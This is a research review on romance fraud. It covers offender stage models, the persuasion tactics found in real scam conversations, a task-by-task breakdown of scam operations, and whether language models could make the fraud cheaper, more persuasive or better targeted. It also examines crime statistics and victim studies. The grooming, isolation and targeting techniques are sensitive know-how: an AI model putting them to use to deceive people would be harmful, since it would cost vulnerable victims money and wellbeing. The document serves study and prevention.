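# Large language models and romance fraud: cost, persuasion, targeting and protection

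## How romance fraud works, stage by stage

Romance fraud is taking money or other assets from someone by faking a romantic or close personal relationship with them. The offender writes as a persona, an invented identity that usually includes stolen photographs, and often keeps the relationship going for weeks or months before money is involved. Some offenders work alone, while others work in scam compounds, guarded sites mostly in Southeast Asia where workers, many of them trafficked, run online fraud. Much of the crime is never reported to the police, partly because, as *When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (2026) notes, victims may not at first recognise what happened to them as fraud. Research that relies on victims therefore draws on people who realised they had been defrauded and were willing to talk about it.

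The crime predates the internet. *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* (Whitty, 2015) describes a postal version in which men who bought adult magazines answered personal advertisements from women who did not exist, and later received requests for money. The online version appeared around 2007 or 2008. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) reports that romance-baiting, in which the false partner steers the victim into a fake investment, emerged in China in early 2016 and has since spread worldwide.

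### The main forms

In the classic online form, the persona claims to have an emergency. A soldier posted to Iraq needs a fee to ship his belongings home, or a student has had a car accident on the way to the airport. The victim sends money as a gift or a loan, believing it will bring the first meeting closer. Some of the women in Whitty's research thought a soldier was sending them bags of cash and gold, and they travelled to Ghana to sign for the bags. Armed men held them in a house for several days, showed them some of the money and let them go, and most of the women kept paying after they got home.

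Romance-baiting uses a fake investment rather than an invented emergency to get money from the victim. The offenders pose as someone rich, mention investing in passing, and offer to teach the victim on a website or app they control. The platform shows gains and often allows an early withdrawal, which makes it look legitimate. After the victim deposits larger sums, the offenders invent fees and freeze the account. Many people call this "pig butchering", a translation from Chinese, but Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, avoid the phrase as dehumanising.

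The data do not clearly separate these two forms. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (Acharya and Holz, 2024) counted romance and investment cases as pig butchering whenever the grooming was prolonged, so its data include fake partners who only asked for emergency help.

In celebrity impersonation, the scammer poses as a real famous person. In that study, four of the 25 X users who described the scammer's methods had encountered a fake celebrity. Among the victims whose stories Acharya and Holz found on YouTube, those who had dealt with fake celebrities became suspicious within hours or days, while victims of ordinary romance scams took one to six months. Such a sample would not include people who still believe they are talking to the celebrity.

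In paid chat with false profiles, a dating or chat site charges for messages and has staff or software answer as members who do not exist. The site profits for as long as the conversation lasts, so it does not need to invent a hospital bill or a trading platform to get money from the customer. Whether a site commits fraud can depend on what its terms disclose.

### Crime scripts and the two stage models

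Criminologists study offences like these with crime script analysis, which breaks an offence into the steps an offender has to complete and records the different ways of completing each one. The idea of a script comes from Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's 1977 work, and Derek Cornish popularised it in criminology in 1994, according to Rossy and Ribaux. Crime scripts are useful for prevention because a step that offenders cannot skip is a good place to stop them. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet* (2023) reviews scripts of online fraud for this purpose.

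*Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) sets out a detailed script for romance fraud, based on 50 earlier studies. The script has nine scenes: preparation, choice of target, first contact, the move to a private channel, grooming, the request for money, the payment, a final attempt to extract money through blackmail or threats, and an aftermath in which the offender may come back for more. Few of the actions within these scenes are universal. Nearly all offenders create a persona and a profile, but only some forge passports. The order also varies, because when a victim balks at paying, the offender goes back to grooming and tries again later.

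That script, like the rest of the literature, rests on little direct evidence from offenders. None of the ten earlier stage models that Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan compared used such evidence, and most of the 50 studies relied on victims, investigators or case files. Nobody has yet tested the script against a new set of cases.

Whitty's model is the one that researchers refer to most often, according to the systematic review *Tainted Love* (2023). She published it in a five-stage and a seven-stage version. The longer one, which Whitty (2013) sets out in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, rests on interviews with 14 women and six men, most of them three to five hours long. Sixteen of the 20 had lost money, between £300 and £240,000. The stages are:

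1. The victim hopes to find an ideal partner.
2. A profile appears that seems to describe one.
3. In the grooming stage, the offender builds trust through daily messages and may end by asking for a small gift, as a test.
4. In the "sting", the offender asks for money, either a little at first or a lot at once for a crisis.
5. Further crises or small requests follow until the money runs out, the victim leaves, or someone (usually the police) reveals the fraud.
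6. In a few cases the offender persuades a victim who has nothing left to perform sexual acts on a webcam, and may use the recording for blackmail.
7. The victim returns to the same offender or falls for a new one. One offender posed as a police officer who could recover the lost money for a fee.

Everyone Whitty interviewed went through the first three stages, including the four who lost no money, and she argues that grooming determines who goes on to pay. One interviewee recognised the scam when a woman writing from Nigeria asked him for money after two weeks. He was also writing to a false partner, supposedly in Romania, who had waited more than a year before asking, and he believed that relationship was real. Knowing about the scam had protected him only from the offender who asked early. This is a single case, but it suggests that public warnings may not be enough.

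The Hook, Line and Sinker model describes romance-baiting from the scammers' side. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of scam operations, most of them low-level chat workers, who type the messages, along with five victims. In the Hook, chat workers contact strangers in bulk, through "wrong number" texts or dating profiles, and use the first few conversations to learn their age, job, family, daily routine and experience of investing. They drop people who seem poor or unreceptive and coax the rest onto an encrypted app. The Line is a long period of daily messages that builds trust. In the Sinker, senior staff take over the most promising victims and bring them to the fake investment platform.

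Both models move from contact to a long period of trust-building and then to money. Whitty's second stage falls in the Hook, her third is the Line, and her fourth and fifth are the Sinker. The models differ mostly in what their informants could see. Whitty's interviewees could not have told her about screening, because people whom an offender drops after a few messages do not become victims. Workers in a compound know about screening but know less about what happens to a victim a year later, which may be why Hook, Line and Sinker ends when the offender takes the money, while Whitty's model goes on to second frauds. The hand-over to senior staff happens in large organisations, not when an offender works alone.

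### What studies of the conversations found

Complete transcripts are rare, and most accounts of how offenders persuade people come from victims' memories. Two recent collections of real messages are therefore worth examining closely.

*The Language of Romance Crimes* (Carter, 2024) analyses 71 extracts from 30 real cases. Victims supplied most of them, and those involving sexual blackmail came from public sources. One victim and fraudster exchanged 1,134 messages in a month, another pair more than 14,000 in six months, and a third more than 88,000 in eleven months, or over 260 a day. Carter chose the extracts as representative moments, so they show how a technique works but not how common it is.

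Spokoyny and colleagues collected their own conversations using Chatterbox, a system they built to pose as potential victims on social media and wait for scammers to write. Over seven weeks in July and August 2025, it talked with 568 scammer accounts, mainly about whatever the scammers brought up. The scammers believed they were dealing with real targets, so the researchers could observe and quantify how they actually behave. But nobody ever paid, and the conversations averaged only 44 messages.

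Early intimacy has the broadest support of any technique. Whitty drew on 200 posts from a support forum, what appear to be the same 20 interviews, and a police specialist, and found that offenders declared their love within a week or two of first contact. Acharya and Holz sorted 2,570 narratives from two public databases of fraud reports. Of the 1,280 that described emotional manipulation, 340 reported "love bombing", a flood of affection in a short time. The counts for the five categories add up to exactly 1,280, which suggests that each narrative was given only one label, so the true share is probably higher. In the Chatterbox conversations, Spokoyny and colleagues found appeals to liking and affinity 95.7% of the time.

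Offenders also build intimacy by appearing vulnerable. In Carter's extracts, they present themselves as widowers, newcomers to online dating, or people still recovering from an unfaithful fiancée. This keeps them from looking like predators and makes the victim feel responsible for not hurting them. Some also warn the victim about fraudsters. Scammers likewise asked Chatterbox, unprompted, whether it had met any scammers. The trick appears in two unrelated collections, which suggests it is fairly standard.

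Mirroring, in which the offender copies the victim's tastes and habits, appears at all levels of skill. When one Chatterbox persona said that it tried to go to bed by 23:00, the scammer claimed to go to bed around 23:30. Another scammer, writing to a supposed baseball fan in Baltimore, mistakenly sent him updates on the Ravens, an American football team. Spokoyny and colleagues found claims of common ground in 78.5% of conversations. A language model sorted the conversations into types, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the ranking of types by frequency.

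Offenders use secrecy to cut victims off from people who might object. The criminologist Cassandra Cross and colleagues showed in 2018 that this closely resembles domestic abuse. According to Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, that work described offenders who ask victims to hide the relationship from friends and family, overwhelm them with affection so that they have no time to think about money, and punish hesitation with sudden silence. Carter also compares these tactics to coercive control, but adds that offenders seldom need to order secrecy. Instead, they act secretively themselves by confiding a money problem that "nobody else" knows about, and the victim becomes secretive too. In the report databases, 210 of the 1,280 manipulation narratives were about isolation.

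Requests for money usually start small. Most of the offenders in Whitty's interviews used the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone who has agreed to a small request finds it harder to refuse a larger one because refusing would be inconsistent. Some instead asked for a large sum and settled for less. One man whose fake girlfriend asked for £2,000 for a flight sent half, and she claimed to have found the rest. Others claimed a crisis the first time they asked for money. After about a month of grooming, one woman gave more than £90,000 over a single weekend.

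Spokoyny and colleagues found scarcity or urgency in only 6.7% of conversations, while it made up a fifth of the manipulation narratives that Acharya and Holz counted (260 of 1,280). Timing probably explains most of the gap. In conversations with Chatterbox, payment accounts or cryptocurrency addresses typically came up after about 75 messages, and most conversations stopped well before that. Carter, who could follow cases to the end, found that urgency generally arrives with the request for money and would look out of place any earlier. This makes the fraud harder to detect, because most of the conversation contains little except friendliness.

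### Which tasks are writing

Offenders work partly from scripts. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers had scripted dialogue to copy and paste, and training in how to give a target "emotional value". Much of the work therefore already consists of producing the right text at the right moment. The table separates these text-based tasks from the others, across the three stages of romance-baiting and what comes before and after them.

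| Stage | Writing | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Backstory, profile text, scripts for staff | Recruiting and training workers, obtaining photographs, buying identities, forging documents |
| Hook | Opening messages, screening questions, the request to switch apps | Registering and running accounts |
| Line | Daily conversation, keeping the persona's story consistent | Selfies and other images, voice and video calls, gifts |
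| Sinker | Investment advice or crisis stories, replies to doubts, fake customer support | Running the fake platform, paying out early withdrawals, receiving and laundering money |
| Afterwards | Blackmail, offers to "recover" the loss | Trading lists of past victims |

Much of the other work is cheap. Workers told Gressel and colleagues that profiles often came with identities bought for $70 to $100, and one had heard from his team leader that a ready-made copy of an investment site, including source code, cost a little over $200. Video calls are harder to fake in bulk, but they are rare. For these calls, operators bring in a stand-in for a few minutes or use a deepfake (synthetic video of a face). In the Chatterbox data, scammers sent images in 21.8% of conversations, video clips in 3.7% and audio in 1.3%.

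The money must finally leave the victim's control, by bank transfer, money-transfer service, gift card or cryptocurrency, and pass through enough hands to hide its origin. Whitty describes offenders persuading victims with no savings to forward other victims' money, often without understanding what it was. Well-written messages help recruit these victims, but the transfer still needs a real account at a real institution.

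Scammers asked to move to a private app in 63.4% of the Chatterbox conversations. They asked early, after a median of 11 messages according to one figure in the paper and 24 according to another. Once the conversation moves, the dating site or social network where the two met can no longer see what they write.

### Language models and AI agents

A large language model, or model for short, is an AI system that is trained on text and writes replies in conversation. It is first trained to continue a passage plausibly, then to follow instructions and keep up a character. Whoever deploys it can set that character in a standing instruction that the other party never sees. Gressel and colleagues explain that a model has no feelings but has learned how to express sympathy in writing from a vast amount of fiction and supportive conversation. It can also use details from earlier in a chat if they fit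 within its context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

A relationship of 14,000 messages may well exceed the model's context window, and a model alone cannot open an app or send a photograph. An AI agent connects a model to memory and tools, so it can do these things and carry on a long task without a person directing each step. Chatterbox, which plays the victim in conversations with scammers, comes close to being an agent. It gave its model 37 personas with fixed life histories, carried conversations from one platform to another and sent synthetic selfies on request. Its longest exchange lasted 46 days and 487 messages. People supervised it throughout, approving the first ten interactions with each scammer and checking in at least every ten messages after that.

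Spokoyny and colleagues showed that a supervised model can play the victim in a romance scam for weeks, even though scammers often test whether a target is real. A model posing as a victim only has to reply to scammers, who badly want to believe it is real. Playing the scammer is harder, because the model has to win over someone without that motive and then get them to act.

Whether language models make romance fraud worse depends on uplift, meaning how much more harm someone can do with AI than without it. Uplift has three parts.

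Finding out whether a model does the writing for less than a chat worker requires comparing the cost of running an agent through a whole conversation with what an operation spends on a worker over the same period, including food, housing and guards. Records from inside scam operations would be better still, because they would show whether the saving was large enough for anyone to change an already profitable business. Cheaper conversations would also matter less if accounts or laundering turned out to limit the number of victims.

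Useful evidence on persuasion would come from a study in which people talk with both a model and a human for days or weeks, without knowing which is which, and are then asked to give something up. Compliance with a request is stronger evidence than ratings of trust, and a payment is stronger evidence than compliance with a harmless request. No ethical experiment can take money from a deceived participant, so some of the evidence will have to come from real cases in which investigators can establish whether a person or a model wrote the messages.

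The effect on targeting is the hardest to establish. Models might help offenders find vulnerable people, such as those whose bereavement, isolation or cognitive decline makes fraud more likely or more harmful. A test could measure how well a model identifies such people from a profile or a few messages, but detecting a change in who loses money would require victim data from before and after offenders adopted the tools. Models could also make offenders less selective. Operators screen people in the Hook because the Line takes so much labour, and they would have less reason to turn anyone away if that labour became nearly free.

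## What crime reports and bank figures show

If language models have made romance fraud cheaper, more persuasive or better targeted, crime reports should eventually show more victims, larger losses or a different mix of victims. Official figures from the United States, Britain and Australia cover the years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Several rose sharply in 2025, but the figures did not all move in the same direction, and they are based on different definitions of romance fraud.

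### The official series

The most detailed series comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the website where the FBI collects reports of online crime. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), losses in the "confidence/romance" category rose 38% in 2025, to $929 million. The FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report* gives a slightly higher figure for 2021, $956 million. The category also covers scammers who pose as friends or relatives, so it includes "grandparent scams", in which a caller pretends to be a family member in trouble.

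The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, pools reports from many organisations in a separate database. The FTC (2026) says romance losses rose 22% in 2025 to "$1.48 million". This must be a misprint for billion, because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* gives the agency's total for the first nine months as $1.16 billion.

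The FTC left IC3 complaints out of its early analyses of romance scams and first included them in the one covering 2022, so adding the FTC and IC3 totals would count some victims twice. The change also makes the FTC's early figures hard to compare with later ones. BCTV's *New data spotlight shows reported losses up nearly 80 percent from 2020*, a reprinted FTC release, puts losses at $547 million in 2021. The FTC total for 2023 was $1.14 billion, but some of the increase may come from the added complaints.

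In Britain, the City of London Police's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply* counts 10,784 reports in 2025, 29% more than in 2024. *Anyone can be a target of romance fraud* (2025), by ROCUWM, the regional organised crime unit for the West Midlands, puts losses at £106 million in the year to March 2025. The journalist Elizabeth Greenberg gives 9,449 reports for the same 12 months. The two periods share three months, so their figures are not independent.

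Australia has two series on romance scam losses, and they moved in opposite directions in 2025. Losses reported to Scamwatch, a government website, fell from A$34.3 million in 2023 to A$23.6 million in 2024, then rose to A$28.7 million in 2025, according to Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Romance scams surged again last year* (2026). The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) combines Scamwatch data with data from banks, a cybercrime reporting site and a victim support service, and removes identifiable duplicates. By that count, romance losses fell 10.8% in 2025. Only about a fifth of the combined total was reported to Scamwatch. The banks' data contained A$50.9 million in romance losses, far more than Scamwatch's, perhaps because victims who want their money back have a reason to tell their bank first.

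| Series | Period | Reports | Losses | Average loss | Age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, FBI | 2021 | 24,299 | $956.0m | $39,300 | — |
| US, FBI | 2022 | 19,021 | $735.9m | $38,700 | — |
| US, FBI | 2023 | 17,823 | $652.5m | $36,600 | 60 and over: 6,740 reports, $356.9m |
| US, FBI | 2024 | 17,910 | $672.0m | $37,500 | 60 and over: 7,626 reports, $389.3m |
| US, FBI | 2025 | 23,159 | $929.3m | $40,100 | 60 and over: 10,188 reports, $584.0m |
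| US, FTC | 2023 | 64,003 | $1.14bn | $2,000 (median) | — |
| US, FTC | 2025 | — | $1.48bn | $2,020 (median) | — |
| UK, ROCUWM | April 2024 to March 2025 | 9,449 | £106m | £11,222 | 50–59: most reports |
| UK, City of London Police | 2025 | 10,784 | £102m | £9,500 | 55–74: nearly half of losses |
| Australia, Scamwatch, Consumer Affairs Victoria | 2023 | — | A$34.3m | — | — |
| Australia, Scamwatch, Consumer Affairs Victoria | 2024 | — | A$23.6m | about A$8,000 | — |
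| Australia, Scamwatch, National Anti-Scam Centre | 2025 | — | A$28.7m | over A$8,500 | 65 and over: A$8.1m, the most of any group |
| Australia, combined, National Anti-Scam Centre | 2024 | — | A$156.8m | — | — |
| Australia, combined, National Anti-Scam Centre | 2025 | — | A$139.9m | — | — |

The FBI averages are total losses divided by complaints. None of the amounts allow for inflation.

### More victims or larger losses

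In the FBI series, complaints rose 29% in 2025 and the average loss rose 7%. Most of the increase in total losses therefore came from additional complaints.

The British figures show a different pattern. Between the 2024–25 financial year and calendar 2025, reports rose by 14%, the average loss fell by about 15%, and total losses fell slightly. The City of London Police think that growing awareness and confidence in reporting may explain part of the rise. That could also lower the average loss, if people who lost small amounts used not to report them. The same pattern would appear if the fraud became cheaper to carry out and offenders began targeting people with less money. The totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

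Losses are also unequal, with most victims losing far less than the average and a few losing far more. The FTC presents $2,020 as the loss "per person" in 2025, but this has to be a median, the amount that half of the victims exceed. Dividing the losses for the first nine months by the 55,604 reports in that period gives about $21,000 per report. Global Dating Insights reports a median of $2,218 for the third quarter, when about 11,200 people reported losing a total of $398 million, an average of about $35,500.

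A few cases can therefore noticeably change a national total. One British victim lost £2.66 million in 2024–25, about 2.5% of all romance fraud losses reported that year. Across all types of fraud, the FTC found that losses reported by Americans aged 60 and over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024, largely because of individual losses above $100,000. Romance scams were a common cause of losses that size. A technology that helped offenders find or keep a few more wealthy victims could raise the total considerably while barely changing the number of reports.

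### Age

In the FBI data, the average loss rises steadily with age. Romance complainants in their twenties lost about $13,300 each in 2025, those in their forties $24,800, and those aged 60 and over $57,300. The oldest group filed 44% of the complaints and reported 63% of the losses. Differences in savings probably explain at least some of this. The oldest group also accounts for about three-quarters of the increase in romance losses between 2024 and 2025.

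Some of that growth may come from better records. People who file a complaint do not have to give their age, and according to the FBI's *2023 IC3 Elder Fraud Annual Report*, only about half of all complaints in 2023 included it. By 2025, 78% did. As more people give their age, the count of older victims grows even if nothing else changes. Among romance complaints in 2025, 94% included an age, so the age breakdown for that year is fairly reliable. The trend since 2023 is less certain, because a smaller share of romance complaints may have included an age in the earlier years.

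British and Australian figures also show the heaviest losses among older people, although the age bands differ. Men made 55.5% of romance reports to Scamwatch in 2025, but women accounted for 61.6% of the losses, according to Consumer Affairs Victoria. The British police likewise found that men reported more often and women lost more.

### What the counts leave out

Few fraud victims complain to an official body, so a small change in the share who do can greatly change the number of reports. The FTC cites a study in which 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government entity or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The rate for romance fraud may be different, but if the share who complain rose from 4.8% to 6%, reports would rise by a quarter without any additional fraud. American and British reports of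 romance fraud rose by about that much in 2025.

Some victims cannot report a fraud because they do not yet know about it. In Operation Level Up, the FBI looks for people who are losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud and contacts them. It notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% were unaware they were being scammed. These victims of investment fraud overlap with victims of romance fraud but are not a sample of them.

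That overlap is probably the largest problem in the romance statistics. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so a romance-baiting case can count as romance or investment fraud, but not both. In 2025 the FBI recorded 61,559 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud, with $7.2 billion in losses. It lists dating apps, text messages, social media and advertisements among the places where these scammers first make contact, but it does not count how many pretend to be a friend or lover. If a tenth of that money went to scammers posing as romantic partners, true losses to romance fraud would be almost 80% higher than the official figure.

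Romance fraud reports also include investment cases. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency make up 26% of the FBI's romance complaints and 42% of the losses. British police say romance fraud is often combined with a fake investment, and investment fraud is also the much larger category in the UK. City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* puts investment fraud losses at £879.8 million, more than eight times the romance total.

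This makes the earlier fall in American romance fraud losses hard to interpret. They fell by about $300 million between 2021 and 2023, while losses to investment fraud of all kinds rose by $3.1 billion. Offenders may have switched from invented emergencies to fake investments, victims may have started describing the same experience differently, or fewer people may have fallen for the older form of romance fraud. All three could be true at once. Adding romance and investment losses together would not show which explanations are right, because investment fraud need not involve a relationship.

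### Whether AI drove the rise

Romance fraud complaints to the FBI showed no obvious increase in the first two years after ChatGPT's release, which fits poorly with the simplest AI explanation, that chatbots increased this fraud as they spread. Complaints fell 27% between 2021 and 2023, were almost flat in 2024, and then jumped, but both complaints and losses remained below their 2021 levels. The fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and some decline was likely anyway because the pandemic had moved much of social life online in 2021.

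A later effect is still possible. Criminal groups may have needed time to adopt the tools, and the models of 2025 could carry on a much longer and more convincing conversation than those of early 2023. The jump would be consistent with that. But combined Australian losses fell in the same year, when offenders targeting Australians had access to the same models, so any effect of AI was not large enough to raise measured losses everywhere. However, the organisation that supplies the Australian bank data stopped identifying which banks each year's figures cover, and the National Anti-Scam Centre advises caution in comparing the two years. Prevention may also have hidden an effect of AI. According to the Centre, dating platforms, social media companies, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and police worked together in a taskforce on romance scams from July to December 2025.

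Comparing romance fraud with other crimes weakens the case further. In the FBI data, romance complaints rose 29% between 2024 and 2025, compared with 46% for credit card and cheque fraud, 48% for identity theft and 87% for government impersonation. If models had been especially useful for long emotional conversations, romance complaints should have grown faster than complaints about crimes that need little conversation. The FTC's count of government impersonation also rose, which the agency attributes partly to bulk text messages about unpaid road tolls. A general increase in crime, reporting or both seems to have raised complaints in most categories in 2025.

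This comparison is only rough. AI may have helped with several of those crimes too, which would make them a poor control group. Phishing also seems well suited to a machine that writes fluent messages, but its figures are mixed. Complaints fell by 1%, while losses tripled.

#### What an "AI-related" complaint is

The FBI's 2025 report includes an "AI Related" label, which is absent from the figures for 2023 and 2024. The label applies when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". FBI analysts review complaints where they consider it appropriate and add details such as the crime type and adjusted loss, but the definition does not require anyone to examine the messages or establish that a model wrote them. Elsewhere in the report, the FBI describes romance complaints with this label as having a "likely AI-nexus", a stronger claim than the definition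 supports.

By this measure, 22,364 complaints of all kinds involved AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Only 626 of them were romance complaints, with losses of $19 million, or about 2% of all romance losses. More than $5 million of that apparently came from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative's voice rather than posing as a partner. The average loss in the AI-related romance complaints was about $30,400, lower than the average for all romance complaints.

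Even if none of the 626 recorded frauds would have happened without AI, they would account for only 12% of the additional romance complaints in 2025 and 7% of the additional losses, so they cannot explain most of the rise. They are also a poor measure of how often offenders use AI, because victims who believed they were talking to a real person have no particular reason to mention a language model. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams likewise do not realise how far AI may be involved.

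Victims may also report AI when the offender didn't use it. A victim may blame AI for a photograph that was stolen, or mention it because the fake investment platform promised automated trading "with AI". The second error could substantially affect the figures for investment fraud, which accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. The count could therefore be higher or lower than the number of frauds in which offenders used AI.

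In Britain, reports of all kinds of fraud in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and the associated losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, according to the City of London Police. Offenders were probably using AI more, but victims had also heard much more about it, and both changes would increase the number of reports. The £9.6 million is less than a tenth of what British victims lost to romance fraud alone in 2025. British investigators have noticed more AI-written messages and AI-generated images in romance cases, which is evidence that offenders use the tools, but the police have not published a count of those cases or compared their losses with those in other cases.

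#### What data would isolate an effect

Language models could help offenders in three ways, each of which would affect the figures somewhat differently. Cheaper conversations should produce more victims and perhaps smaller average losses. Greater persuasiveness should raise the proportion of contacted people who pay. Better targeting should change who the victims are. Complaint data are least useful for measuring persuasiveness, because they seldom include people who ignored a message, and a success rate can't be calculated without counting those people.

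Reporting forms could ask victims to upload the whole conversation and give the dates of first contact and the first request for money, along with the amount of each payment. This information would be more useful than a victim's guess about whether AI was involved. The dates matter because a fraud reported in 2025 may have begun in 2024, when the offender had different tools. Investigators could look for signs of automated writing in the conversation, though text alone will rarely prove who or what produced it. Account records from AI companies, or devices seized from offenders, would be much better evidence.

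With such records, researchers could follow criminal groups before and after they adopted a model and compare them with groups that had not yet done so. They would need to know how many people each group contacted, how many staff it had and how much money it received, since a growing group may have hired more workers as well as bought software. The comparison would be stronger around events such as an AI company closing a group's accounts. That group's number of new victims should then drop relative to groups that kept their access, unless it quickly moves to another model.

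Offenders who wrote poor Finnish or Danish before 2023 gained more from a fluent model than those who already wrote good English. If bad writing had been limiting romance fraud, losses should therefore have grown faster in countries with less widely spoken languages than in English-speaking ones, after allowing for differences in reporting and banking rules. The American, British and Australian figures cannot be used to test this because all three countries mainly use English.

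Researchers would also need a measure of fraud that does not depend on complaints. A survey that asks a random sample of people the same questions each year would show whether there were more victims or whether victims were only more willing to report. Britain already uses its general crime survey to estimate how much fraud goes unreported. But romance fraud is uncommon, so a survey would need a very large sample to detect a change of 20 or 30% in a single year.

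## What studies of victims show about vulnerability and harm

Crime reports give victims' ages and losses, but not whether someone was lonely or newly widowed before the fraud began. To learn more, psychologists and criminologists have compared victims with other people. They found smaller and less consistent differences than the popular image of the lonely, elderly victim suggests.

The word "vulnerable" has three meanings in this research. A person may be more likely to be contacted by scammers, more likely to pay once contacted, or more badly hurt by a given loss. Someone can be vulnerable in one of these ways but not the others. A woman in her forties who uses several dating apps probably hears from far more scammers than a housebound widower does, but he may be more likely to send money, and losing £5,000 may do him more damage.

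### Who hears from scammers

AARP, an American organisation for people aged 50 and over, commissioned a nationally representative survey of 1,008 people in that age range in November 2025. Nearly one in ten had experienced an online romantic approach that led to a request for money or encouragement to invest in cryptocurrency. People aged 50 to 64 reported this at more than twice the rate of those aged 65 and over, probably in part because they are more active online. The question excluded approaches that ended before money came up, so the true rate of contact is higher.

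A much larger British survey also found less victimisation among older people, though it covers all cybercrime. Havers, Tripathi and colleagues (2024), in *Cybercrime victimisation among older adults*, analysed interviews from 2019–20 with 35,069 people in England and Wales, excluding those who had not been online in the past year. Among 16- to 24-year-olds, 9.1% had experienced cybercrime in the previous 12 months, compared with 2.7% of people aged 75 and over. After adjusting for differences such as health and occupation, the odds for the oldest group were about a quarter of those for the youngest (odds ratio 0.24). These figures reflect both how often people encounter fraud and how often they fall for it, and older people spending less time online is a plausible reason for much of the gap.

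Lazarus, Tickner and McGuire (2025), in *Cybercrime against senior citizens*, argue that online fraudsters often target older people because of their age. The surveys do not rule this out, since offenders may prefer older people, who tend to have more savings, but still reach mostly younger people, who use the apps more. How fraudsters make contact also matters. *Fear of fraud amongst older adults* (2025), based on almost 2,000 postal questionnaires from clients of a British charity, reports a higher rate of fraud than the national rate for their age group, and frequent further attempts, largely by telephone.

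### Who falls for the persona, and who pays

In *The online dating romance scam*, Buchanan and Whitty (2013) tested six traits that might explain why some people believe in a false partner: loneliness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), sensation seeking and romantic beliefs. They gave the same questionnaires to 853 members of a dating company's British sites and to 397 users of a support website for romance scam victims. Of the dating site members, 137 said a scammer had fooled them, but about 20 had lost money. On the support site, 325 of the 367 people in the main analysis had believed a scammer, and 211 of those had lost money.

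In both samples, only romantic beliefs distinguished victims from non-victims. The difference came from idealisation, the belief that a true love will make a nearly perfect partner. Each extra point on the idealisation subscale was associated with 11% higher odds of having been fooled among the daters and 25% higher odds among people on the support site.

| Group | People | Idealisation (average) | Loneliness (average) | Age (average) |
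|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating site, not fooled | 697 | 10.0 | 46.3 | 46 |
| Dating site, fooled | 137 | 11.8 | 48.1 | 48 |
| Support site, not fooled | 42 | 8.1 | 44.2 | 46 |
| Support site, fooled but lost nothing | 114 | 10.5 | 44.8 | 52 |
| Support site, lost money | 211 | 11.5 | 48.7 | 53 |

The effect appears to be larger than Buchanan and Whitty concluded. They judged it too small to be of much practical use, having converted the 25% figure into a standardised difference of 0.12, which would be tiny. That conversion suits a comparison between two groups, but the 25% refers to a single point on a scale with a standard deviation of about four points. The averages differ by about half a standard deviation among the daters and three-quarters on the support site, which are medium-sized effects or larger by the usual conventions.

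Even so, idealisation would be a poor way to pick out victims. If the scores follow a bell curve, and we randomly pick one dater whom a scammer had fooled and one who had not been fooled, the fooled dater would score higher only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The larger gap on the support site is harder to interpret, because the 42 non-victims had chosen to visit a website about scams and may have been unusually sceptical. Among the victims there, idealisation did not predict who went on to lose money, and the full romantic beliefs scale predicted it only weakly.

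Gay men may be a neglected group of victims. In this sample of daters, nine of the 124 gay men had lost money, compared with nine of the 589 heterosexual men and women, though these numbers are too small for a reliable estimate. British police had presumed that most victims were heterosexual women of middle age or older.

Whitty (2016), in *Do You Love Me?*, again examined victims' psychological characteristics. Later papers draw on her work to describe victims as mostly middle-aged, well-educated women, and *Romance Scams* adds that they tend to be impulsive and prone to addiction. The description of victims as impulsive is somewhat at odds with Buchanan and Whitty's earlier study, in which sensation seeking, a closely related trait, made no clear difference. Education offers no obvious protection in either study. Almost two-thirds of Buchanan and Whitty's dating sample had a degree, as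 did nearly half of the support-site sample.

#### Loneliness

The evidence that lonely people are more likely to pay is weak. Loneliness did not predict victimhood in either of Buchanan and Whitty's samples. In the support-site sample, people who had lost money were lonelier on average than those who had been fooled but lost nothing, but the difference disappeared once the analysis included the other traits. The loss may also have made them lonelier, because they answered the questions afterwards.

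Cole (2024), in *SCAMMED BY LOVE*, surveyed 31 American victims who had lost an average of $133,647. Neither loneliness nor trust was significantly related to the amount lost. But with so few people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so Cole could easily have missed a moderate effect. Havers and colleagues found that people living alone were no more likely to experience cybercrime than people in larger households, though living alone is only a rough stand-in for loneliness.

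Loneliness might still matter earlier, by leading people to join dating sites where scammers look for targets. Studies that compare online daters with each other cannot detect this, because everyone in them has already joined. Offenders may also look for lonely people even if those people are no more likely to pay. *Online Romance Fraud as a Form of Emotional and Economic Partner Violence* (2025), a Norwegian review of 39 publications, states that fraudsters deliberately target loneliness. It cites Buchanan and Whitty, but they studied victims' traits, not offenders' choices.

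#### Age

Studies disagree about whether older people are more likely to lose money. Havers and colleagues found that the odds of a financial loss were about four times as high for cybercrime victims aged 75 and over as for younger victims (odds ratio 4.25). But the survey included only 113 victims of that age, and just a quarter of all victims answered the question about loss, so the estimate is probably based on a few dozen older people at most.

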